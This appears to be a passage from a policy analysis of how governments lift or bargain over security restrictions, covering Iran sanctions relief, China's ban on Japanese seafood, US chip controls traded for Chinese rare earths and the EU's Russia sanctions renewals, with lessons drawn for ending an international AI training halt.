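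The missile threat was real. The secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council said in November 2026 that Iran had hit the council's members with over 7,000 missiles and drones during the war, Khaleej Times reported. But Iran fired them after the United States and Israel had attacked it, so the number is evidence of Iran's capability and doesn't show whether the twelve demands would have prevented the strikes.

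The United States could have held out for a broader deal in 2015, but it chose a narrow one and kept separate sanctions for its other complaints. It could have offered to lift those sanctions in exchange for limits on missiles. Defenders of the withdrawal would say that they were too weak, because the oil and banking sanctions caused most of the damage. That is a good argument for asking for more before granting relief, but a weaker one for taking relief back from a state that has met the agreed conditions, because other states will expect the same to happen to them.

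Whether Iran should accept a later agreement depends partly on how long it expects relief to last. As an invented example, suppose Iran loses 60 units at the start by complying, then gains 10 units a year from relief. If it expects the relief to last ten years, it expects to gain 100 units from it and should comply. The relief that began in January 2016 lasted about 28 months before Trump announced US withdrawal from the nuclear deal. If Iran expects the next relief to last only that long, it expects to gain about 23 units and should refuse, unless it gets at least another 37 in advance.

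Iran's insistence on relief before nuclear concessions fits this reasoning, though the November midterm setbacks for Trump's party also emboldened Iran's leaders. Washington has a similar worry about Iran. If it lifted the blockade and released the money first, it would have only Iran's promise to discuss the nuclear programme later. Some of the uranium is probably buried deep under a mountain near Natanz, where inspectors cannot go while the war continues.

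## China's ban on Japanese seafood, 2023 to 2026: a safety measure and a political dispute

The IAEA's report on Iran ended UN sanctions in 2016 only because the Security Council had agreed in advance that it would. No such agreement existed when the agency reviewed Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the Pacific. In July 2023 the agency found that the release would do almost no harm, but China banned all Japanese seafood imports on 24 August, the day the release began. China partly lifted the ban in June 2025, after testing samples itself. It stopped imports again that November, twelve days after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to respond with force.

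### What the agency found

Contaminated water has been building up at the plant since the March 2011 accident. The operator, TEPCO, treats it with a system called ALPS, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO then dilutes the water with seawater until the tritium is within Japan's safety limits, and will release it over decades.

In 2021, Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan. The agency set up a task force with outside experts from eleven countries, including China, who did not represent their governments. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". It has reaffirmed this since the release began, most recently in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Publication of the IAEA Report* (2026).

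The IAEA's finding could not oblige China to import Japanese seafood. Under its statute, the agency can apply safety standards to a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Japan had made the request, so the agency was assessing Japan's conduct and had no authority over China's imports. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in the report's foreword that the release was Japan's decision and that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of it. Still, the finding made China's position harder to defend, because China now had to explain what the agency had missed if it called the release dangerous.

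### A ban without an end date

China's General Administration of Customs (2023) said in *Announcement No. 103 of 2023* that the ban was meant to prevent radioactive contamination of food and protect Chinese consumers. The announcement set no end date. A senior customs official complained that Japan had acted unilaterally and ignored strong international doubts, according to China Daily's *China imposes import suspension on Japanese aquatic products*. China also wanted long-term monitoring that let other affected countries take their own samples, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained in *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024).

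Before the ban, China bought more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025). These sales were worth about 87 billion yen in 2022. The ban cut them almost to zero, and shipments did not resume until a batch of scallops arrived in early November 2025. China probably lost much less, since its importers could buy seafood from other countries.

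### What the trade rules require

China said that the ban complied with the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety. Under the agreement, a state must normally base food safety restrictions on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a state with insufficient evidence to restrict imports provisionally, based on whatever relevant information it has, including information from international organisations. The state must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

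China later called the ban an emergency and precautionary measure, which suggests it was relying on this exception. Japan could reply that the evidence was already sufficient, because the IAEA had spent two years assessing the plan. The WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in trade disputes, held in 2003 that a provisional measure is justified only if the evidence is too weak to support a proper risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. China could answer that a two-year review could not settle the effects of a release that would last for decades.

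The IAEA's finding would have been important evidence in such a dispute but would not have decided it. The agreement refers to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, not the IAEA, for food safety standards, and a state may set stricter limits if it can justify them scientifically.

The rules also work slowly. The agreement doesn't define a reasonable period, and the Appellate Body decided in 1999 that the length depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. A restriction stays in force unless the state that imposed it lifts it, and a state that wants to force this has to bring a case. Japan brought one in May 2015 over South Korea's restrictions on fish from around Fukushima. It won on most points in 2018 but lost the main ones on appeal in April 2019. Another case could have taken just as long, and the WTO does not normally award compensation for sales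 lost before a ruling, so Japan had good reason to negotiate with China directly.

### Extra sampling and a partial reopening

On 20 September 2024, the two governments announced an understanding, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Shared Recognition between Japan and China* (2024). Japan accepted additional monitoring under the IAEA, in which participating countries would take their own samples and compare laboratory results. China promised that it would then begin adjusting the ban "based on scientific evidence" and steadily restore imports of products that met its standards.

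The understanding did not specify how many samples China needed, which results would be acceptable or when imports had to resume. China could therefore keep the ban for a long time without clearly breaking its promise. The IAEA said the new measures built on its existing monitoring and would let more countries take part. The measures gave the Chinese government results from its own laboratories, which it could accept more easily than a review that Japan had requested.

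Sampling began in October 2024, and China announced that its analysis had found nothing abnormal. In May 2025 officials agreed on the technical requirements for resuming exports, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong's *More than two years have passed since the discharge* (2025). On 29 June, 22 months after the ban began, Chinese customs repealed it and again allowed imports of seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures.

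Newsgd's *China conditionally resumes Japanese sea food imports* sets out the conditions for resuming trade. Companies whose exports China had suspended had to register again before resuming them. Each shipment needed a health certificate, a certificate of origin and proof that it had passed a radioactivity test. Chinese customs could restrict imports again if it found a violation or if Japan failed to supervise its exporters properly.

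Seafood from Fukushima, Tokyo and eight other prefectures remained banned. Four of the ten (Gunma, Tochigi, Saitama and Nagano) have no coast, so the release into the sea cannot explain why China excluded their freshwater fish. China had restricted food from the same ten since soon after the 2011 accident, and the IAEA's review of the release did not cover the older restrictions. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, gave no date or test result when reporters asked when China might readmit the ten, according to China Daily's *Japanese seafood imports conditionally resumed* (2025).

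Mao also said that China still opposed the release. China had reopened most of the market while the release that led to the ban continued. The samples may have reassured Chinese officials that the fish was safe. Improved relations under Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, may also have made China more willing to act on the results.

### The halt of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Takaichi told Japan's parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, could be a "survival-threatening situation". Japanese law allows the country's forces to fight alongside an ally in such a situation. At a press conference the same day, Mao said that China would step up supervision of Japanese seafood and restrict imports at once if it found a risk, but she did not announce that it had found one, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Japan/Aquatic Products* (2025).

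China told Japan on 19 November that it was suspending imports of Japanese seafood. According to the news agency Jiji, cited in Adnkronos' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025), China would do this by no longer accepting applications to re-register Japanese exporters. Officials and news agencies gave several explanations for the suspension.

| Explanation for the halt | Who gave it | Does it concern food safety? |
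|---|---|---|
| Japan had not supplied technical materials it had promised | Mao Ning, in public | Yes |
| The water release needed further monitoring | Unnamed sources, to the news agency Kyodo | Yes |
| Public anger over Takaichi's remarks meant there was no market for the seafood | Mao Ning, in public | No |
| China was using seafood as a "political diplomatic card" | A manager at a Japanese food company, to Jiji | No |

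Mao gave both explanations in the same answer, recorded in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025* (2025). The official reason for the halt was the missing materials. In reply to another question, she urged Japan to retract Takaichi's remarks and threatened countermeasures if it refused. But she did not promise that a retraction would reopen the seafood market, so China never publicly made retraction a condition.

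If China did want a retraction in exchange for reopening the market, the demand was unrelated to food safety, because a retraction would not have changed the amount of tritium in the seafood or supplied a missing document. Mao's point about the market was also a weak reason for a government to stop imports. If nobody wanted Japanese seafood, importers would have stopped ordering it on their own.

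Chinese consumers were probably not very hostile to Japanese food. *日中経済関係の現在*, an analysis published by Nippon.com, describes a visit to a Beijing branch of the Japanese sushi chain Sushiro just after Takaichi's remarks, when customers without a reservation faced a three-hour wait. The chain grew from 69 branches in mainland China in November 2025 to 134 by the end of October 2026. Its success suggests that anger over Taiwan had not put many Chinese consumers off Japanese brands. It does not prove that they would have bought seafood from Japan, because Sushiro can buy its fish elsewhere.

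Stopping registrations also made the halt harder to challenge than the 2023 ban. *The Irish Times* called the halt an unofficial ban, and in *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026), The Rio Times could not confirm its legal status. WTO rules do require states to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". In 2006 a WTO panel found that the European Union had broken this rule by delaying approvals of genetically modified crops, but the finding came more than three years after the complaint.

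A state could obstruct the end of an AI halt in the same way, by agreeing that the halt was over and then refusing to process applications for training runs. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly guards against this by treating an application as approved if the agency doesn't respond.

### Safety or politics?

The halt came twelve days after Takaichi's remarks, and other evidence also suggests that the two were linked. China warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and postponed Japanese film releases, according to Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025), and neither step had anything to do with food safety. China had not announced any new evidence of danger. A Chinese laboratory had taken part in sampling near the plant as recently as September, according to *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework*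 (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

China's safety explanation may still be partly true. The June conditions let customs restrict imports if Japan failed in its supervision, and on the day of Takaichi's remarks, before the dispute grew, Mao had promised tighter supervision. Exporters were still registering, so some paperwork may well have been missing. But Mao did not specify which materials Japan had not provided, so outsiders cannot check whether the complaint was justified or whether Japan has since supplied them.

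The missing documents might explain why China delayed some exporters' registrations, but they do not easily explain why it stopped accepting applications from all exporters soon after letting the first scallops in. The political dispute was therefore probably the main reason for the halt, though no public document proves it. The 2023 ban is harder to judge because it followed a real change at Fukushima, and China eased it after testing samples, as it had promised.

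The scientific evidence has continued to support Japan's position. Laboratories, including Chinese ones, had taken part in ten rounds of sampling by August 2026, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong's *More than 3 years have passed since the commencement of the discharge* (2026). Japan had found measurable tritium in only six seafood samples, at about one ten-thousandth of the World Health Organization's limit for drinking water. Japan has an interest in these results, but the IAEA's findings are consistent with them. Japan was still asking China to re-register exporters promptly and to readmit seafood from the ten prefectures.

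The political dispute has hardly changed. In January 2026 Takaichi said that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan, but she did not retract her remarks. On 6 November a Chinese spokesman blamed Japan entirely for the bad relations, Sputnik reported in *日媒：外交关系恶化冲击经济，“中国风险”再凸显* (2026). Takaichi and Xi shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen later that month but held no bilateral talks, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. As of 25 November, Japan still refused China's demand for a retraction.

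If China hoped the seafood halt would help force Takaichi to retract her statement about national security, it has not worked so far. Seafood is a small part of Japan's trade with China. Japan's total exports to China rose from 13.6 trillion yen in the first nine months of 2025 to 15.8 trillion yen in the same months of 2026, even though China had added other trade restrictions. Retracting the statement to restore seafood sales would also embarrass Takaichi, especially after China demanded it in public.

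The ban seems likely to last a long time. China usually lifts import restrictions of this kind after a change of government in the exporting country, according to Jiji's report in The Nation, *15 years on*. The food company manager who spoke to Jiji said his firm was already building a supply chain that did not depend on China.

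## Chips and rare earths, 2025 to 2026: technology controls traded between the United States and China

In July 2025, American officials said they had made a security control on AI chips part of a trade deal with China. They were more open than China, which never said publicly that Japan could end the seafood halt by making a political concession. The United States restricts sales to China of chips used to train AI, and China restricts exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. Each government says its controls protect national security, and each has relaxed some in return for relief from the other's. These two states would be the council's only members in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so their record is probably better evidence about how they would end an AI halt than the sanctions on Iraq or Libya.

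### Two sets of controls

Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed a weaker one, the H20, that it could sell there without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion.

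Five days earlier, China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths. It did not ban the exports, but its Commerce Ministry wanted to know who would use the metals and approved applications slowly. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

China had gone further with some other minerals, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. These minerals are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of its antimony, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

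A licence requirement is convenient to bargain with because the government can slow approvals without changing the law, and outsiders cannot easily tell why. The same was true of China's registration of Japanese seafood exporters. Neither country's technology controls had written conditions for ending them or a certifier to report on the danger, so each government could relax its own whenever it liked.

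### The H20 and the magnets

The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May 2025, but American officials soon complained that rare earths were still arriving too slowly. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft engine parts to China. After further talks in London in June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington would withdraw those measures as the rare earths arrived. It lifted the software restrictions in early July.

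Bessent told Congress in June that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths. But on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20. Lutnick said the next day that the administration had put the H20 into the trade deal with the magnets, and Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used in Geneva and London.

The demand for magnets was unrelated to the danger that had justified the control. The H20 had not changed since April, and faster deliveries of magnets would not make a Chinese supercomputer less capable. Lutnick also defended the sales on strategic grounds, saying that Chinese developers who bought American chips would come to depend on them. If he was right, the United States should have allowed the sales whether or not China delivered magnets.

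In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. Trump confirmed the arrangement and said he had first asked for 20%. The payments do nothing to prevent military use of the chips, and they give the government a financial interest in higher sales of a product it restricted on security grounds.

China bought few H20s after the United States relaxed its control on the chip to get magnets. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the chip, and unnamed sources told reporters that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that October.

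### Both governments suspend new controls

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced that it would extend its rare earth controls to five more metals and to some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Companies that wanted the materials for advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, would need case-by-case approval. China also added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

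Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur, where the agenda also included fentanyl, farm trade and American measures against Chinese shipbuilding, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2025). Trump and Xi settled the terms in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

China suspended its October controls for a year and also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States delayed its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies and kept its higher tariffs suspended, both until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

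The deal left some of China's controls in place, although the White House claimed in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. A year later, China still required licences for many of these minerals and banned exports to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

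The restrictions would return unless someone extended the relief, as under the suspension of sanctions that the UN Security Council offered Iraq in 1999. In this case, though, each side could bring back restrictions on the other.

### A stronger chip for a larger payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20. Five months earlier, Lutnick had defended the H20 sales by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

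The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. Some addressed the danger by barring military use of the chips and requiring an independent laboratory in the United States to test them first. The government collected the payment, which was unrelated to the danger, as a 25% tariff when the Taiwan-made chips passed through the United States on their way to China. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) calls this a "chip tax". It would raise $250 million on sales of $1 billion.

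Few H200s seem to have reached China under these licences. In January, unnamed sources said that Chinese customs officers had been told to keep the chips out. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to develop its own chips. He gave no shipment figures. He also said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, after Trump took a "very firm line".

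Officials publicly acknowledged some of the links between these decisions, while others rest on little more than the order of events.

| Step | Evidence that it was linked to something else |
|---|---|
| December 2024: China bans three minerals | Inferred from timing, one day after new American chip controls |
| April 2025: China licenses seven rare earths | Inferred from timing, two days after Trump announced global tariffs |
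| April 2025: US requires a licence for the H20 | None stated; the government cited supercomputers |
| July 2025: US promises to license the H20 | Lutnick and Bessent linked it to the trade talks |
| August 2025: 15% payment | Unnamed sources first, then confirmed by Trump |
| October 2025: China widens its controls | Inferred from timing, after the American rule on affiliates |
| November 2025: both sides suspend controls | Both governments announced the exchange |
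| December 2025: US allows the H200 | Trump stated the payment; a link to rare earths is only inferred |

The evidence is strongest for the H20, because the officials who made the concession described it as a bargain themselves. They had a motive to exaggerate, since an unpopular decision is easier to defend as a bargain than as a retreat. But Lutnick and Bessent gave similar accounts, and Bessent's contradicted what he had told Congress a month earlier.

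### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Commersant reported that China also promised at the summit to address American concerns about rare earth shortages. The two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage their economic relations.

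The United States and China gave the AI talks a more definite form when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had defined an incident or explained what each would have to tell the other.

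The rest of the agenda was mostly economic. The recommended tariff cuts would cover $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reported that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that talks on rare earth shortages would continue. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

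No official said that the AI dialogue depended on coal, tariffs or rare earths, and none of the reports on the summit claims that it did. Leaders often announce unrelated agreements together because they meet only a few times a year, so a shared agenda is not evidence that the items on it were linked.

The same people were handling trade and AI, though. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 23 September and then announced a two-month extension of the trade truce. The weekend before, Bessent had focused on the AI incident channel in talks with Chinese officials. A team that covers both subjects can trade one for the other more easily than separate teams can, but it may also be better able to keep a trade dispute from stopping the AI talks.

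At the first official AI dialogue between the two governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, China objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI sector, including chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China did not make this a condition for talking about safety, but the objection suggests that it would probably bring up chips in any negotiation over an AI halt, especially if the halt itself limited how many chips each side could use.

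The American government also wanted to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### A new chip rule three days before the next summit

The next exchange on AI was due in November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they tested advanced models before release and kept humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that he had earlier suggested later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

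On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on the overseas data centres where Chinese companies were renting chips they could not buy. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

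The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre that later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). With similar rules, an American government could prolong an AI halt even for companies in third countries.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. In the 2025 deal, the United States had agreed to delay one export rule but had made no general promise to stop adding chip controls. China may have been relying on something the leaders said in private. It may also have concluded that controls included in one deal should not change without a new one.

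The leaders still discussed AI on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military operations. These accounts describe a conversation between the leaders but do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place in the form agreed in September.

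China did not carry out its threat immediately. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on its October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January, when the trade truce ends. Glaser inferred from the dates that the minerals extension was meant to roughly match the truce. China also kept talking about AI despite the new chip rule. This is some evidence that the two governments can handle these issues separately, though China may have been saving its leverage for January.

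The extensions leave little time for negotiation. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China said it reserved the right to respond. Xi was expected to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Companies can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, so the United States could still soften it while the two sides negotiate over the truce.

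### Should security controls be for sale?

Some people in Congress and at research organisations objected to the American concessions. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued in July 2025 that the H20 was better than anything Chinese companies could make themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit* treats the theft of America's best technology as non-negotiable and warns that China trades away minor items while protecting its strategic priorities. It accepts limited cooperation with China, so it opposes trading particular things rather than all bargaining.

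The H20 decision is hard to reconcile with the government's stated reason for the control. If the chip could strengthen Chinese supercomputers in April, it could still do so in July. If the danger was never serious, the government had used a security claim to create something it could trade. Either way, China has reason to treat the next American security control as negotiable. American companies and allied governments may also be less willing to bear the burden of a control that Washington could soon trade away.

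Defenders can answer that magnets matter to national security too, because the American armed forces need rare earths and China was restricting them at the time. A government that refused to trade any of its controls would have had to get the metals another way, such as through higher tariffs or years of investment in new mines. The H20 was also well below Nvidia's best chips. On this view, the United States accepted a small risk to remove a larger one, as governments ordinarily do.

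Washington may also have had little choice. The Straits Times, in its report on the minerals ban, says that Chinese export controls helped force the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war. If so, the chip concessions are better evidence of China's leverage than of whether American officials thought selling the chips was safe. China would then have been the state making an unrelated demand, and the United States would have relaxed its own restriction to satisfy it.

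Trading away technology controls is easiest to justify when the danger is a matter of degree and falls mainly on the state that accepts the risk. Selling a rival somewhat better chips fits this description fairly well. But if the parties had begun an AI halt because they feared losing control of an AI system, ending it early would put every country at risk.

This case therefore mainly shows the risk that a state will relax a restriction in return for something else while the original threat remains. China has ordered few chips, which has limited the consequences so far, but that was China's choice, not a safeguard in the American licences. The demand for rented computing power suggests that Chinese companies still want American chips, including ones more powerful than the H200.

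## European Union sanctions on Russia: leverage over renewal instead of lifting

The UN sanctions on Iraq continued until the Security Council agreed to end them. EU sanctions on Russia instead lapse on a fixed date unless all 27 member states agree to renew them, usually for six months. A government that wants something can therefore threaten to let them end. Hungary did this for years, Slovakia began doing it in 2024, and France did it in September 2026.

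The sanctions come in two sets with separate expiry dates. The economic set, which restricts trade, finance and energy, began in 2014 and grew sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EU governments used to renew it every January and July. The other set freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, and the governments used to renew it every March and September. Any one government therefore had four chances a year to demand something in return for agreeing to a renewal.

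### January 2025: a gas pipeline

On 1 January 2025 Ukraine let a contract for carrying Russian gas to central Europe lapse, to deprive Russia of the income. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia were due to expire a month later. DW's *Hungary's Orban threatens to block EU sanctions on Russia* (2025) reported on 24 January that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, wanted the pipeline reopened in return for his vote to renew them. According to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary lets EU extend Russia sanctions*, Hungary had three conditions, including assurances about the security of pipelines.

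The governments reached a deal by 27 January, less than a week before the sanctions were due to expire. If the sanctions had lapsed, Russia could have recovered billions in frozen funds, according to E&E News' *Hungary backs down in EU Russia sanctions standoff*. Hungary settled for a statement from the European Commission, the EU's executive, that did not promise any gas would flow. The Commission said it would keep discussing gas supplies with Ukraine, was willing to involve Hungary and Slovakia, and would ask Ukraine for assurances about oil pipelines, according to TRT World's *EU extends Ukraine-related Russia sanctions after Hungary's approval*.

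Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, claimed that his country had received the guarantees it wanted. He added that Hungary had not committed to approving the next renewal, according to Daily News Hungary's *EU sanctions against Russia*.

The demand was unrelated to the danger behind the sanctions. The EU wanted Russia to have less money for its war, and reopening the pipeline would have given it more. Hungary had a real energy problem, and Szijjártó said neighbouring countries lacked the infrastructure to replace Russian oil and gas. But the dispute over it was mainly with Ukraine, which had no vote on the sanctions.

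### March 2025: names on a list

The EU's sanctions list of about 2,400 people and organisations was due to expire on 15 March 2025. Hungary vetoed its renewal three times that week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Hungary argued renewal would complicate peace negotiations, but also asked the EU to remove eight people from the list. They included the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov and two founders of the Alfa Group conglomerate, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven.

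According to Eunews (2025), Hungary originally demanded the removal of nine names, and the ambassadors settled the matter on 14 March at their last possible meeting. The EU removed four living people and three who had recently died, but kept Usmanov, Fridman and Aven on the list.

Hungary's demand was closer to the purpose of the sanctions than the demand about gas, because a person should come off the list if the evidence against them is poor. One of the four, the businessman Vladimir Rashevsky, had won a court case against his listing in July 2024, as the law firm Harneys notes. Diplomats told Reuters that the EU removed him because the case against him was weak, not because of Hungarian pressure.

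The EU gave no public reason for removing the other three: the businessman Vyacheslav Kantor, Usmanov's sister Gulbakhor Ismailova, and Mikhail Degtyarev, then Russia's sports minister. A government that asks for several removals at once can mix people who have a good case with people who do not, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which removals were concessions.

### December 2025: a freeze that continues by default

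The economic sanctions also froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. In late 2025 the EU considered using this money to back a loan to Ukraine. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that one veto at a renewal could have forced the money's return to Russia. The veto could also have left Belgium liable.

On 12 December the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, adopted a separate ban on transferring the money. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

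| | Under the renewable sanctions | Under the Article 122 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| If the governments cannot agree | The freeze lapses | The freeze continues |
| To keep the freeze | Unanimous vote every six months | No vote |
| To end the freeze | One state refuses to renew it | The Commission proposes it and a qualified majority agrees |

*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets three conditions for release. Russia must end its war against Ukraine, pay enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harming the EU's economy, and have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for that economy through its actions. The Commission must review the regulation every year, and its first report is due by 31 December 2026.

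A freeze that continues by default could have given each government a veto over ending it, but the drafters required only a qualified majority. Blocking that majority takes at least four states, so Poland, for example, could not hold up a release alone to get more farm subsidies. The Commission has more leverage, because the Council can act only on its proposal. It also writes the annual report, so it both certifies whether the conditions for release are met and decides whether a vote takes place. The third condition leaves it a good deal of discretion.

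### Objections in court

The main legal objection is that the freeze is foreign policy, which the EU normally decides unanimously. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), legal scholars argue that the Council exceeded its powers by using a majority vote, and warn that this could weaken the security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had also questioned the plan's legality. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the regulation protects the EU's economic stability and therefore has a different aim from the sanctions.

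The objection has some merit, since ending a war and paying reparations are unusual conditions for an economic measure. But the regulation ties the reparations condition to the EU's economy and describes at length how the war has damaged it.

Russia's central bank asked the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026 to annul the regulation, according to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* (2026). The bank objected to the majority vote and claimed that the regulation violated its property rights, its immunity as a state institution and its access to justice. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported that the bank brought a second challenge in September, over EU rules that stop it from recovering about €200 billion from Euroclear.

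The first case was still pending in October 2026, when the court let twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join on the Council's side, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. France and Germany were among the twelve, but Belgium was not. If the court annulled the regulation, the money would presumably stay frozen under the ordinary sanctions until they next came up for renewal, when a single veto could release it.

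### September 2026: prisoners and a lawsuit

The December regulation covered only the central bank's money, so the list and the other economic sanctions still needed unanimous renewal. In June 2026, after Orbán had left office, EU leaders renewed the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six for the first time, extending them until 31 July 2027 (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions*).

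The EU also wanted to extend the sanctions list, which was due to expire on 15 September, for one year. Only Slovakia refused, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb, which cited Politico. *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026) reported that Slovakia insisted on a six-month extension and the removal of several names. A government that uses renewal deadlines as leverage has a reason to prefer shorter terms, because they give it more chances to make demands.

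On 14 September the governments extended the list by seven days, according to HNonline.sk's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026). France publicly cited a "specific national security issue" as its reason for supporting Usmanov's removal, but a senior diplomat in Brussels told AFP that France wanted the release of French citizens imprisoned in Azerbaijan. Luxembourg insisted that if Usmanov came off the list, Fridman should too. Fridman was suing Luxembourg for €15 billion for freezing his assets under the sanctions, according to *EU odpravila sankcije proti Rusoma, Azerbajdžan pomilostil Francoza* (2026).

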